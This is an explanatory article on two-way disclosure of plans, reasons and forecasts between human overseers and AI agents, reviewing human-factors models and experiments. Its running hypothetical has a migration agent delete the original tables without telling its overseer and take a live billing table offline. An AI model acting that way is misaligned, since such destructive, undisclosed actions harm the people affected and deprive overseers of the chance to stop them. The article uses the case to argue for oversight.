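# Mutual disclosure of reasoning between humans and AI agents during operation

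## What mutual disclosure is and why overseers need it

In mutual disclosure of reasoning, an AI agent and the human who oversees it keep each other informed during the work of what each is trying to do, why, and what each expects to happen. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this bidirectional transparency. They developed the idea largely for military robots and unmanned vehicles. The need for it now also arises in offices, where people give long tasks to software agents that run on language models.

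### A database migration

Suppose a company gives a software agent the job of moving its customer database to a new server. The agent is a language model that can run commands as well as produce text. The database has 300 tables, with separate ones for addresses, orders, billing details and so on. One engineer oversees the agent, and she will be held responsible if records go missing.

In the first case, the agent hides its plan. The engineer's screen shows only a progress bar. To save space, the agent intends to delete each old table as soon as the new copy has the same number of rows. The engineer assumes the old tables will stay in place for a week as a fallback. The row counts match, but the copying has garbled every date in the orders table, and by the time she notices, the originals are gone. The agent's plan was neither malicious nor especially stupid, but she couldn't object to it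 because she didn't know about it. One line on the screen announcing the deletion would have been enough for her to forbid it.

Now suppose the agent shows everything but the engineer leaves something out. The plan on her screen is to take each table offline while copying it, so that nobody can change a record partway through. This is sensible for 299 of the 300 tables, but the billing table must stay online because customers pay at all hours. The engineer knows this so well that she never mentions it, and nothing in the database records it. The agent takes the billing table offline at four in the afternoon, and payments stop. Because the agent had shown its plan, she could have caught the problem, but only by spotting one line among 300. It would have been easier to tell the agent at the start, in one sentence, that the billing table had to stay online.

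This second kind of silence is common. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sorted 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by reason. The most frequent reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction; another 5% of interruptions changed the requirements partway through. These figures are rough, since a Claude model did the sorting and the largest category combines what the person forgot to say with what the agent got wrong. Still, *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) also starts its list of the field's difficulties with instructions that often leave out something the work requires, and with the agent's need to tell a person's lasting preferences from passing constraints.

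Many of the automation-related airliner accidents of the 1990s happened when the crew had one goal and the flight management computer another, according to the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). For example, the crew might be trying to stay on the approach path while the computer was executing a go-around, which abandons the landing. The Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, thought better pilot training could help, but that future systems might also need more awareness of what the operator is trying to achieve.

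### The terms

Here, an *agent* is an AI system, robotic or software, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with some independence. The migration program is an agent because it decides in what order to copy the tables and what to do when a copy fails. A script that runs the same forty commands every night is not an agent, because it makes no such decisions. The *overseer* is the human who works with the agent, can redirect it and is responsible for the result. Many of the studies use the term "operator" instead.

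*Agent disclosure* is what the agent tells the overseer about its plans, reasons, forecasts and uncertainty. In the migration, the agent might say that the orders table will go offline for about six minutes, but that this estimate is shaky because the table has grown since the last backup. *Human disclosure* is what the overseer tells the agent, or lets it observe, about her goals, constraints, reasons and state. Examples are the sentence about billing and access to her calendar, where the agent could see that she is in a meeting until three and will not answer questions. *Two-way disclosure* means that both happen during the work.

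Agent disclosure should give the overseer *situation awareness*. *Situational Awareness*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE, describes human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's three-level model as the most widely adopted account of it. At the lowest level, perception, the engineer sees that the agent has copied 180 of the 300 tables and has just taken the addresses table offline. At the second level, comprehension, she puts these facts together and realises that the agent is working from the smallest table to the largest and taking each one offline in turn. At the highest level, projection, she expects the agent to reach billing at about four o'clock, because it is one of the largest tables, and payments to stop when it does. Each level depends on the ones below it, and a progress bar provides barely enough information for the first.

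All this reading and inferring costs her something. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, defines *workload* as the cost, to the human operator, of accomplishing what a mission requires. The questionnaire in her title is the usual instrument for measuring it, and NASA, where Hart developed it in the 1980s, calls it the gold standard for workload as people themselves perceive it. A person rates a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration and performance. Since people mean different things by "workload", each rater also goes through the fifteen possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that matters more to her own idea of it. The number of times she picks a scale is its weight *w*, and the overall score is a weighted average of her ratings *r*:

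workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15

Say the engineer rates the afternoon at 80 for mental demand, 60 for time pressure, 40 for frustration, 50 for effort, 30 for performance (a high number here means she thinks it went badly) and 5 for physical demand, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Her score is 890 / 15, or about 59 out of 100.

Nobody can say whether a score of 59 is too high. Hart surveyed 550 studies that used or reviewed the questionnaire and still thought the field was a long way from a "redline", a score above which workload is excessive on any task. Many researchers average the ratings without weighting them. In the 29 studies that compared the two methods, the unweighted average was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes equally so. Hart also observed that watching a system that seems to demand almost nothing can be very tiring, because boredom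 is itself a strain, so a bare progress bar does not necessarily spare the engineer any effort. Studies that measured both workload and situation awareness found that the two rose together, moved in opposite directions or were unrelated, so a designer cannot assume that an overseer who understands more has a higher or lower workload. Some later experiments do find that disclosure takes attention away from other work.

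*Calibrated trust* means relying on the agent when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *Overreliance* is accepting its proposal when it is wrong; older studies call this "complacency" or "automation bias". The opposite error is rejecting good proposals. Suppose the migration agent asks for approval of twenty steps, of which eighteen are sound. An engineer who approves all twenty without reading them makes the right decision 90% of the time, but her trust is not calibrated at all, because she accepted the two bad steps as readily as the good ones. A researcher therefore can't learn much from her acceptance rate or overall accuracy, and has to count separately how often people accept good proposals and how often they refuse bad ones. Mirsky and colleagues similarly argue that designers should aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance.

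### Before, during and after

People can learn about an agent from its maker's documentation before it starts work, from what it discloses during the work, and from its records afterwards. The Defense Science Board similarly distinguished between establishing a system's trustworthiness during design and judging it at run time, when circumstances vary in ways that no designer foresaw. For later review, the Board asked for auditability, meaning that the machine can preserve and communicate an unalterable, comprehensible record of the reasoning behind its actions.

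In the migration, the engineer could learn from a manual that the agent generally takes tables offline before copying them, but not that today's billing table is unusually large. A log could show her the next morning that the agent took billing offline at 16:02, and why, but by then she could not prevent it. Only a message at 15:50 gives her the chance to keep payments running. The manual, log and message can share material. One explanation may serve both the overseer on the day and an investigator a month later, and the Board suggested giving human teammates a history of the system's training, much as a soldier's rank and service record give others some idea of what to expect from him.

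An overseer may also know a plan without being able to change it. The engineer may read at 15:50 that billing is about to go offline and find that her screen has no pause button, or that pausing would leave the table half on one server and half on the other. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2007 field study in which scientists worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, which would have cleared up many misunderstandings, and they wondered why it had made certain decisions. They also had no authority over the actions that only the robot could perform. Better explanations would have addressed the first two problems but would not have given the scientists that authority. Conversely, an engineer who has a stop button but cannot see the plan has no way of knowing when to press it.

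### What a teammate needs

Johnson and colleagues sort these needs into three kinds. *Observability* means making the relevant parts of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, task and surroundings, visible to others. *Predictability* means acting so that others can rely on one's actions when planning their own. *Directability* means being able to direct others and take direction from them.

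They intend each of these to apply to the engineer as well as the agent, though most discussions apply them only to the machine. The engineer is observable to the agent if it can see her calendar. She is predictable if she has promised to review every deletion within ten minutes and does so, because the agent can then schedule its work around her. She takes direction, in the broad sense they give the word, whenever the agent warns her of something that ought to change what she does next.

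That broad sense slightly blurs the line between disclosure and control. When the engineer mentions that billing must stay online, she both discloses a constraint and steers the agent. An agent can also become predictable without sending a message, for example by always working from the smallest table to the largest. Disclosure mainly serves observability, but Johnson and colleagues advise against maximising even that. They write that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, and that a designer should aim for enough to support the ways in which the two parties depend on each other.

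Some of those dependencies are hard, in their terms, meaning that the work cannot proceed without them. The agent cannot copy a table without a password, so it will ask for one. Others are soft, meaning that the team can manage without the help but does better with it, as when one person tells another that it has started to rain. Much of what matters in the migration is soft. The agent can copy the tables without anyone mentioning billing, and the problem appears only when payments stop, which may be why such things go unsaid.

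### From supervisory control to language models

In supervisory control, the older model for people working with automation, a person assigns tasks to one or more machines and then monitors their performance. This suits work that divides cleanly, but it works less well when a machine's fitness for a task changes with the situation, or when what one party does depends on what the other is doing. *How to make automated systems team players*, which predates *Coactive Design*, argues that many joint systems perform adequately only because the people in them are resourceful enough to cope with uncommunicative machines. It recommends building in observability and directability from the start, so that users can see what the automation is doing and will do next.

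By 2016 the US military had taken up the problem. The Defense Science Board listed six barriers to trust in autonomous systems:

- The machine does not sense or reason as a person does, so it may be working from different assumptions about the same scene.
- It lacks awareness of its own condition or its surroundings, and may not register that it has left the conditions its designers had in mind.
- It offers low observability, predictability, directability and auditability.
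- Human and machine have little mutual understanding of their common goals.
- The interfaces between them are ineffective, and too slow when time is short.
- The system learns, and so outgrows the tests it passed before it went into service.

Two-way disclosure bears most directly on goals and observability. It can also reduce the effect of the difference in reasoning, if the machine gives its reasons in a form that a person can follow, and it makes learning systems less surprising. But it cannot make an agent aware of something it has missed. A migration agent that does not detect the garbled dates cannot report them, however much it is designed to disclose.

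*Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018), a US Army Research Laboratory announcement, describes two projects in which Jessie Chen, a psychologist at the laboratory, and her colleagues tested agent disclosure. In one, an agent helped an operator manage several unmanned vehicles of different types. In the other, a small ground robot accompanied an infantry squad. Both projects used the laboratory's Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which sets out what an agent should show. The laboratory reported that people who saw more of the agent's reasoning were better at accepting its correct plans and rejecting its incorrect ones, and that the robot's more open displays improved performance without raising perceived workload. These results call for some caution because the laboratory was reporting on its own work and gave no figures.

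The team was now extending the model to disclosure in both directions. Experiments had already shown benefits from the agent's openness. Chen expected the human's openness to help the agent plan and perform, but this was still a hypothesis. She called the idea conceptually straightforward but "quite challenging to implement in real time". According to the announcement, the difficulty was designing interfaces that could carry disclosure both ways "while not overwhelming the human with too much information and burden".

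In 2018 this concerned a few laboratories and their robots, but language models have since made it a daily matter for programmers. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and users of Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic found that the median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, and some systems that combine several agents now run on their own for hours.

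People also change how they oversee such agents as they gain experience. Newcomers to Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Part of that shift may be people changing a default setting they dislike. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they are still watching. Their oversight is harder in one respect, because they are no longer asked about each step before it happens. A user who has stopped approving steps can notice that the agent is about to take billing offline only if its plan is somewhere she will look.

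## A model of two-way disclosure between human and agent

The SAT model began in 2014 as a list of what an agent should show its operator, and didn't include the human's side until 2018. Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014) to guide displays for military robots and unmanned vehicles. They defined transparency as how well an interface lets an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning, so an agent with excellent reasons is still opaque if the operator's screen doesn't show them.

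### Three kinds of agent disclosure

Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. One prototype control station draws a vehicle's possible route on a map as a dashed line, which turns solid once the operator confirms the plan.

At Level 2, the agent shows why it acts as it does, including the constraints it is working under, the opportunities it sees and the trade-offs between alternatives. For example, it might send a distant drone to inspect a target when another is much closer. Chen and colleagues describe a display in which a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner it could arrive, and fainter the less its equipment suits the task. The nearby drone would appear large but faint, so the operator could tell at a glance why the agent passed it over.

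Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain the forecast is. This information is hard to show well because people misread probabilities. The same change looks slight when written as a rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99, but looks like a fivefold improvement when written as a rise in odds from 19:1 to 99:1.

The SAT levels are modeled on Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, but they describe what an agent reveals about its own part in a situation rather than what a person knows about the whole of it. Chen and colleagues also drew on the beliefs-desires-intentions framework, which the computer scientists Rao and Georgeff described in 1995. In it, an agent has beliefs about the world, desires (the outcomes it wants) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). The migration agent believes that equal row counts mean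 a good copy, desires a finished migration and intends to delete the old tables. An engineer who could see its belief about row counts would have known what was wrong with the plan.

The third source is John Lee's work on trust in automation. Lee wanted operators to see a system's purpose (what its designers meant it for), its process (whether its algorithm suits the task) and its performance (how reliable, predictable and capable it is), along with the history of each. He wanted this shown in a simplified, graphical form so that it would not overwhelm them. Chen and colleagues put current purpose, process and performance all under level 1, and the history of performance under both level 2 and level 3, so Lee's three categories do not correspond to the model's three levels. Two designers could follow the model faithfully and still assign the same line of text to different levels, which matters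 when an experimenter claims to have compared them.

Unlike Endsley's levels, the SAT levels do not build on one another, and Chen and colleagues call them "simply different aspects" of transparency. They suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. At 15:50 the engineer could read that billing is about to go offline and that payments will stop for forty minutes, and forbid it without learning the reason. If she also knows why the agent takes tables offline, she can suggest a better way, which is to copy billing while it runs and then add the payments made in the meantime.

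The experiments that Chen's group later reviewed don't show whether levels 1 and 3 are enough on their own. Those that compared the levels added them in order, so participants never saw a forecast without the reasoning behind it.

Chen and colleagues did not expect people to trust a more transparent agent more, because an operator who can see that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. They expected workload to rise because there is more to read, though an agent could offset part of the increase by doing calculations the operator would otherwise do in her head.

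### How a change of plan spreads

By 2018 agents could weigh competing priorities in changing surroundings, and some could learn. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, thought the original model might no longer be sufficient. Their Dynamic SAT model keeps the three kinds of information, now called goals and actions, reasoning, and projections, and describes how each affects the others. It uses *feed-forward loops* to show how a change of plan affects reasoning and projections, and *feedback loops* to show how experience affects reasoning and plans.

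Their example is a hypothetical autonomous vehicle that has to visit a tree and a sign. Choosing the tree first changes the vehicle's forecast to include arriving at the tree and exclude arriving at the sign. The choice also limits its reasoning to what helps or hinders the journey to the tree. When the vehicle meets an obstruction on the way, the forecast changes again to account for it.

By the time it reaches the tree, the vehicle has learned something about the terrain and its own handling. This changes how it reasons about the next leg, so it chooses a route that avoids the obstruction. It forecasts that it will reach the sign, but it gets stuck in a mud puddle. Because its actual position doesn't match the forecast, it has to make a new plan, and its goal is now to get out of the mud. The new goal brings new constraints and a new forecast, so the forward loops start again.

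A change at one level can therefore make the others out of date. If the screen updates the vehicle's goal to leaving the mud but still shows the old arrival time at the sign, the overseer has correct information at level 1 and false information at level 3. A designer can show one level without another, but has to remember that the agent's decisions connect them.

The evidence behind the model did not cover this kind of change. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, a report from the same Army laboratory, that the SAT experiments measured static decisions. Each trial was a "frozen slice of time" that did not depend on earlier trials, so participants never had to follow an agent through an episode like the one in the mud.

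### The overseer's privileged loop

Terrain, weather and the overseer all influence the agent's decisions from outside, but Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues give the overseer a *privileged loop*, a direct way into the agent's decision-making. At any time, she can correct the agent's plan, question its reasoning or amend its forecast, for instance by telling the vehicle that the track to the sign floods after rain. To do this usefully, she has to know which factors the agent is considering and how it is using them.

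In their abstract example, an agent reports that it has planned around three constraints, x, y and z. The human knows from intelligence reports, which the agent cannot see, that z is unimportant, and tells the agent to plan around only x and y. As a concrete case, the agent could be planning a drone's route, where x is the battery, y is a no-fly zone and z is a village to avoid because of hostile lookouts. The human knows from the reports that the lookouts left this morning. Dropping z shortens the quickest route from 50 minutes to 30.

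Dropping a constraint can never make the best available plan worse by the agent's own measure, because every route that satisfies x, y and z also satisfies x and y. If *T* is the shortest flight time under a given set of constraints, then

*T*(x, y) ≤ *T*(x, y, z)

An operator who saw only Levels 1 and 3 would have no reason to object, because the route is permissible and the forecast of 50 minutes is accurate. She needs the list of constraints to find the one that is out of date, and the agent can't find it alone because it has no access to the report. An omitted constraint is harder to catch than an outdated one. The engineer in the migration would have had to notice that billing's need to stay online was missing from the agent's list.

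The inequality also holds if the human is wrong about z. If the lookouts are still there, the agent will plan a shorter route past them and forecast success. Chen, Procci and colleagues included this sort of mistake in their 2014 table of possible outcomes, which lists the operator who rightly rejects a faulty plan and then adjusts it incorrectly.

Barnes and colleagues describe two ways of using the privileged loop. The overseer can change the weights that the agent gives to its criteria, or she can change the plan itself. In their example an agent has sent a ground robot to watch a bridge, the robot falls behind schedule, and the surveillance becomes more urgent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent rates each vehicle from 0 to 10 for speed and for concealment and adds the weighted ratings:

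score = *w*₁ × speed + *w*₂ × concealment

The ground robot rates 3 for speed and 9 for concealment, and an available drone rates 9 and 4. With weights of 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for concealment, the robot wins by 7.2 to 5.5. If the overseer swaps the weights, the drone wins by 7.5 to 4.8 and the agent proposes it. Alternatively, she can suggest the drone herself and let the agent work out the implications, such as another site losing its cover. New weights will also govern the agent's next choice, which helps only if the urgency lasts.

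### What each believes about the other

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues also wanted the two parties to share information about the team: who is responsible for what, which tasks need both of them, and what each can do. They took this from research on human teams, whose members predict each other's actions and coordinate better when they have compatible ideas of each other's jobs. In a human-agent team, roles may shift during the work, so the engineer and the migration agent could each assume the other is watching the billing table.

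An agent can also show what it believes about the human. In an early example, the display for a simulated robotic mule that accompanied an infantry squad included what the robot believed the soldiers were doing. If the display showed them resting when they were under fire, they would know not to rely on the robot's next move.

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, had already separated these two kinds of display. *Robot-to-human* transparency is what a robot conveys about itself and its surroundings, and Lyons, then at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, divides it into four models:

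- The intentional model covers why people built the robot and how it will treat them, including when it might override an order.
- The task model covers its current goal, its progress, its capabilities and its errors.
- The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions.
- The environment model covers terrain, weather, possible hostility and time pressure.

Suppose a search robot hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who knows it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, while one who knows it is trying to return to base will suspect a fault.

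*Robot-of-human* transparency is what the robot conveys about its understanding of the person. It consists of a teamwork model, which covers the division of labour, and a human state model, which covers the person's cognitive, emotional and physical condition. For example, a robot that senses that its operator is overloaded might recommend that it take on more of the work.

Both of Lyons's directions are agent disclosure, despite their names, because the robot is the one disclosing in each. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues add disclosure by the human, who makes her own goals, reasons and expectations known. The two ideas complement each other. If the engineer says that billing must stay online and the agent replies that it will leave billing out of the migration, the reply shows how the agent understood her, so she can see that it has misunderstood.

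Such checks matter more with agents than with human colleagues. Barnes and colleagues warn that human teams are only a metaphor for human-agent teams, because an agent works from formal representations and a limited knowledge of the world. For example, a person asked to put down a glass of water looks for a table, while an agent has to infer that the speaker did not want the glass dropped or left on the floor.

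Holder, Huang and colleagues, including Lyons, write as practitioners in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* (2021). Their definition requires both human and agent to be able to get the information they need about the team, understand it and project what it implies. This in effect applies Endsley's three levels to the machine as well. They also look beyond the live display to conceptual design, marketing, training and updates. If engineers choose software whose reasoning nobody can inspect, there may be nothing to display at level 2. Such software could be efficient in some settings, but it would not suit a user who has to justify the agent's recommendations to others.

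Holder had used the SAT levels in this way during the design of an agent that serves as a junior cyber-security analyst. The designers listed the data, assessments and predictions the agent would need and produce, with the uncertainty in each, then worked out how the human would need to interact with them.

### Amount, timing and uncertainty

The SAT model gives designers a list of the kinds of information to consider, but it doesn't specify how much of each to show or when. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of the field for military settings, accepts that transparency has benefits but finds that studies varied widely in the information they provided. It calls for research into which kinds are most valuable in real time, and how and when best to display them.

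The committee reported that researchers disagree about when disclosure should happen. Some argue that real-time disclosure becomes more important when agents learn, because the agents will change and what users were taught about them will no longer be enough. Others think that people in a demanding military operation can't spare the attention to review an agent, so disclosure has to happen in training and briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards. The committee distinguished *display transparency*, a real-time picture of what the agent is doing, from *explainability*, a usually backward-looking account of why. It thought that people under time pressure would decide mainly from the display, and that explanations would mainly improve their understanding for the next occasion.

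This agrees with the 2014 suggestion that the plan and forecast may be enough when time is short, but it fits the constraint example badly. A review the next day would show that z was obsolete, but the drone would already have flown the longer route. Live reasoning seems most worth the screen space when the overseer is likely to know something the agent does not and still has time to act on it.

Agents also have to judge when to speak without being asked, and the SAT model has no rule for this. Holder and colleagues point out that agents are worse than people at recognising that someone needs information.

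The model's treatment of uncertainty is also too narrow. Chen and her colleagues placed uncertainty at level 3 because a forecast depends on many factors that nobody knows precisely. The National Academies committee, following Endsley and Jones, found it at every stage: in the data, in their interpretation, in the forecast, and in whether the chosen action will have the desired result. The robotic mule's display showed uncertainty about more than forecasts, since it drew auras around the icons for things the robot had perceived. The committee was particularly concerned about systems that cannot recognise when they are close to the limits of their competence, much as the migration agent could not recognise the garbled dates.

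### Human authority and the overload hypothesis

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe the exchange as reciprocal, because the human needs to know the agent's plan to intervene well and the agent needs to know the human's intent to plan well. The human still usually has the final say. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues attribute this to the complexity and safety demands of combat, while Barnes and colleagues attribute it to the need to keep a human responsible when decisions are dangerous and time is short. Barnes and colleagues allow exceptions, such as an agent that shoots down an incoming missile once the deadline for a human decision has passed.

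This inequality affects what each side has to disclose. The agent must justify its plan because the human may reject it, but it can obey an instruction to ignore z without being told why. Knowing the reason, that the lookouts left this morning, might still help it plan the next three flights. The human also has to communicate "within the framework of the agent's decision-making process", in the words of the 2018 paper. If that framework has settings for battery, airspace and exposure but none for the villagers' goodwill, she cannot enter a concern about noise.

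Final authority also does not guarantee independent judgement. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite a 1997 study of flight planning in which 36% of the participants who saw a system's poor recommendation before exploring for themselves chose it. They hoped that a reciprocal exchange would reduce this kind of bias.

They hoped it would also relieve information overload. In one of their convoy simulations, an agent that gave too much information produced nearly as much overreliance as one that gave only a recommendation. They reasoned that an overseer who could tell the agent what she needed might get the benefits of transparency without the excess. They introduced this idea with "we posit", and none of the three research programmes they reviewed had tested it. It is plausible for an engineer who says once that she cares only about tables that customers use, and so cuts 300 lines to perhaps 20.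 It is less plausible if she has to keep revising the request as the work changes, because writing instructions also takes attention.

Holder and colleagues noted in 2021 that far fewer studies had examined disclosure from human to agent than the reverse. A year later, the National Academies committee wrote that the benefits of human explanations to an AI teammate were not yet established. It expected such explanations to help in at least some circumstances, particularly if people could give them in ordinary language. But it recognised that people have limited insight into their own reasons and are not always willing to state them accurately.

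## What overseers gain when agents show plans, reasons and forecasts

In a typical experiment on agent disclosure, a person supervises a simulated agent that is sometimes wrong, and the experimenters vary how much of its plan, reasoning and forecast the person sees. Much of the early work came from Chen's group, and most participants were university students. None of the agents was a language model. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, counted only five studies that had varied the level of disclosure this way.

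### Choosing between two plans

The US Department of Defense funded the IMPACT project to develop an agent that helps one operator manage a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports a test of a simulated agent of this kind with college students. For each mission, the agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. Participants had to compare the two, considering the commander's intent, the surroundings, and each vehicle's speed, coverage and equipment. Before each mission they received four intelligence messages, only two of which were relevant.

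Everyone used three displays. The first showed only the plan, such as which boat would search which sector. The second added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a pie chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third added the agent's uncertainty. For example, if the agent did not know how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, the text box included a line about the fog, and the relevant wedge and vehicle icon became transparent.

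Mercado and colleagues counted two kinds of correct decision separately. *Proper use* means accepting Plan A when it is right, and *correct rejection* means choosing Plan B when Plan A is wrong. Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays and the gains over the bare plan, from which the first row follows:

| What the agent showed | Proper use | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 76% | 55% |
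| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing reasons raised the rates of proper use and of catching bad plans by about the same amount. Showing uncertainty hardly changed proper use, so almost all of its benefit was in catching bad plans.

Neither rate alone shows whether a person can tell good advice from bad. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, combines the two. Let *H* be the rate of proper use and *F* the rate at which people accept wrong plans, which is 1 minus the rate of correct rejection. The function *z* converts a rate into a distance along the normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then

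sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Someone who accepts right and wrong plans equally often has a sensitivity of 0, however many she accepts. A negative bias means that she leans towards accepting. Applying the formulas to the average rates in the table gives a sensitivity of about 0.8 with the plan alone, 1.6 with reasons, and 2.1 with reasons and uncertainty. The corresponding biases are −0.29, −0.34 and −0.17. These figures are rough because they come from group averages, but they suggest that reasons made people better at telling right plans from wrong ones without much changing how willing they were to accept plans, and that adding uncertainty made them more willing to reject them.

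The fuller displays did not measurably slow people down or raise their workload ratings. Participants also trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the bare plan. Their trust in its analysis of information did not change, as Mercado and colleagues had expected, because the supporting information was always accurate even when the recommendation was wrong. That accuracy makes the experiment a favourable test of disclosure, since an agent outside the laboratory can also be wrong about its reasons or about how uncertain it is.

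In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020), Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues repeated the experiment with small changes to the interface. All three displays included reasons. The second added a forecast, for instance that one vehicle would arrive first. The third added uncertainty by stating what the agent did not know, such as how long a search for a man would take, and what it was assuming in the meantime, such as that the search would be quick. An overseer who knows the assumption can check it against her own knowledge.

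*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, by Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, reports that performance was again best with the fullest display. If an agent were right in five cases out of eight, an operator who accepted every recommendation would be right 62.5% of the time. At that reliability, the rates that Mercado and colleagues measured would give an overall accuracy of about 68% when the agent showed only its plan, 80% when it also showed its reasons and 86% when it showed uncertainty as well.

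Rated workload again did not change significantly, but this time people took longer to respond when the screen showed more information. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest that they spent the extra time reading. The added information may not be the only reason for the delay, because Stowers and colleagues also changed the layout from the earlier experiment, moving most of the disclosure off the map into a separate area below it.

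The participants did not necessarily like the display that helped them most. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues had warned in an earlier conference paper, *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (2017), that showing uncertainty could reduce trust and perceived usability. Bhaskara also notes that the display with uncertainty received the lowest usability scores in the study, though she could not tell whether the difference was significant. A designer who chose a display by asking users which they preferred could easily pick a less useful one.

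### Keeping track of a ground robot

The IMPACT experiments measured decisions, while the Autonomous Squad Member programme tested whether people understood what an agent was doing. The agent was an infantry squad's simulated robotic mule, which decided for itself whether to keep going, go round an obstacle or take cover.

In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, which Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe, participants followed the robot on a display while watching a virtual landscape for threats. Each person used four versions of the display:

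- The first showed the robot's position, goal, surroundings and remaining resources.
- The second added an icon for the robot's main motive, such as saving time or saving resources.
- The third added predictions, including one, two or three red blocks for low, moderate or severe use of resources.
- The fourth added uncertainty. One solid block beside a half-transparent one meant that the robot expected low use but that moderate use was possible.

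When the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused and participants answered questions about its status, its reasoning and what would happen next. They answered the status questions equally well with every display. They understood the robot's reasoning better when the display included forecasts than when it showed only status and motive. They also predicted the robot's future state better with forecasts than with either of the simpler displays. The effects were moderate, with the display accounting for about 6% of the variation. Trust was also highest with forecasts, and workload did not differ between displays.

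Oddly, the forecast improved understanding of the robot's reasoning, while the motive icon meant to explain that reasoning brought no clear gain. Perhaps an icon that stands for "time" means little until the viewer can see that the robot expects to arrive late. The uncertainty display brought no further improvement. That does not contradict the IMPACT results, because nobody in this experiment had to accept or refuse anything. Knowing that a forecast is uncertain helps a person decide whether to rely on it, but may not help her answer a question about what the forecast is.

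In an earlier study from the same programme, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 college students into three groups. The first saw the robot's current status, the second also saw which parts of the terrain would help or hinder it, and the third saw projections and uncertainty as well. The groups did not differ significantly on the awareness questions or in workload. Trust rose over the session only in the second group.

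Study design may explain part of the difference. Boyce and colleagues compared different people with each other, so a naturally observant student in one group could hide an effect of the display. Selkowitz and colleagues compared each person's answers across displays, which removes that source of noise. Boyce and colleagues also introduced forecasts and uncertainty together, so the effects of the two can't be separated. But their null result still counts against the simple claim that people understand a robot better whenever its screen shows more.

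### Rerouting a convoy

RoboLeader is a simulated agent that directs a team of robots for a human supervisor. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied how explaining RoboLeader's recommendations affected people's overreliance on it. Sixty people with an average age of 21, recruited through a Florida university, supervised a convoy of their own manned vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle.

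As the convoy drove through a simulated city, icons on the map marked possible hazards ahead, and RoboLeader recommended a detour, which the participant accepted or refused. Some text messages from her commander reported that a hazard had cleared, in which case the detour was a mistake. A message arrived about every 30 seconds, including messages meant for other units. She also had to look for hostile figures on the camera feeds and answer questions from command. Each person completed three half-hour missions and received 18 recommendations, 12 right and 6 wrong.

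The first group saw only RoboLeader's recommendation to change route. The second also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third saw both, along with the age of the report behind the reason, such as one hour or four hours.

| | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
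| Decision time, in seconds | 7.64 | 7.51 | 8.14 |
| Trust score, from 12 to 84 | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |

People who saw no reason accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations. A reason of two or three words cut this to about a fifth. People who saw both the reason and the age of the report accepted 44%, significantly more than those who saw only the reason. Six of the eight people who accepted every wrong recommendation were in the group that saw no reason.

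The effect on total score was smaller because only six of the 18 recommendations were wrong, so a participant who accepted everything would still score 12. The gain from 14.10 to 15.70 narrowly missed statistical significance, and the fall to 14.70 was well within what chance could produce. Decision times and overall workload ratings did not differ significantly, nor did the eye-tracking measures of mental effort that Wright and colleagues had for 36 of the participants. Participants in all three groups rejected no more than about one in twelve correct recommendations.

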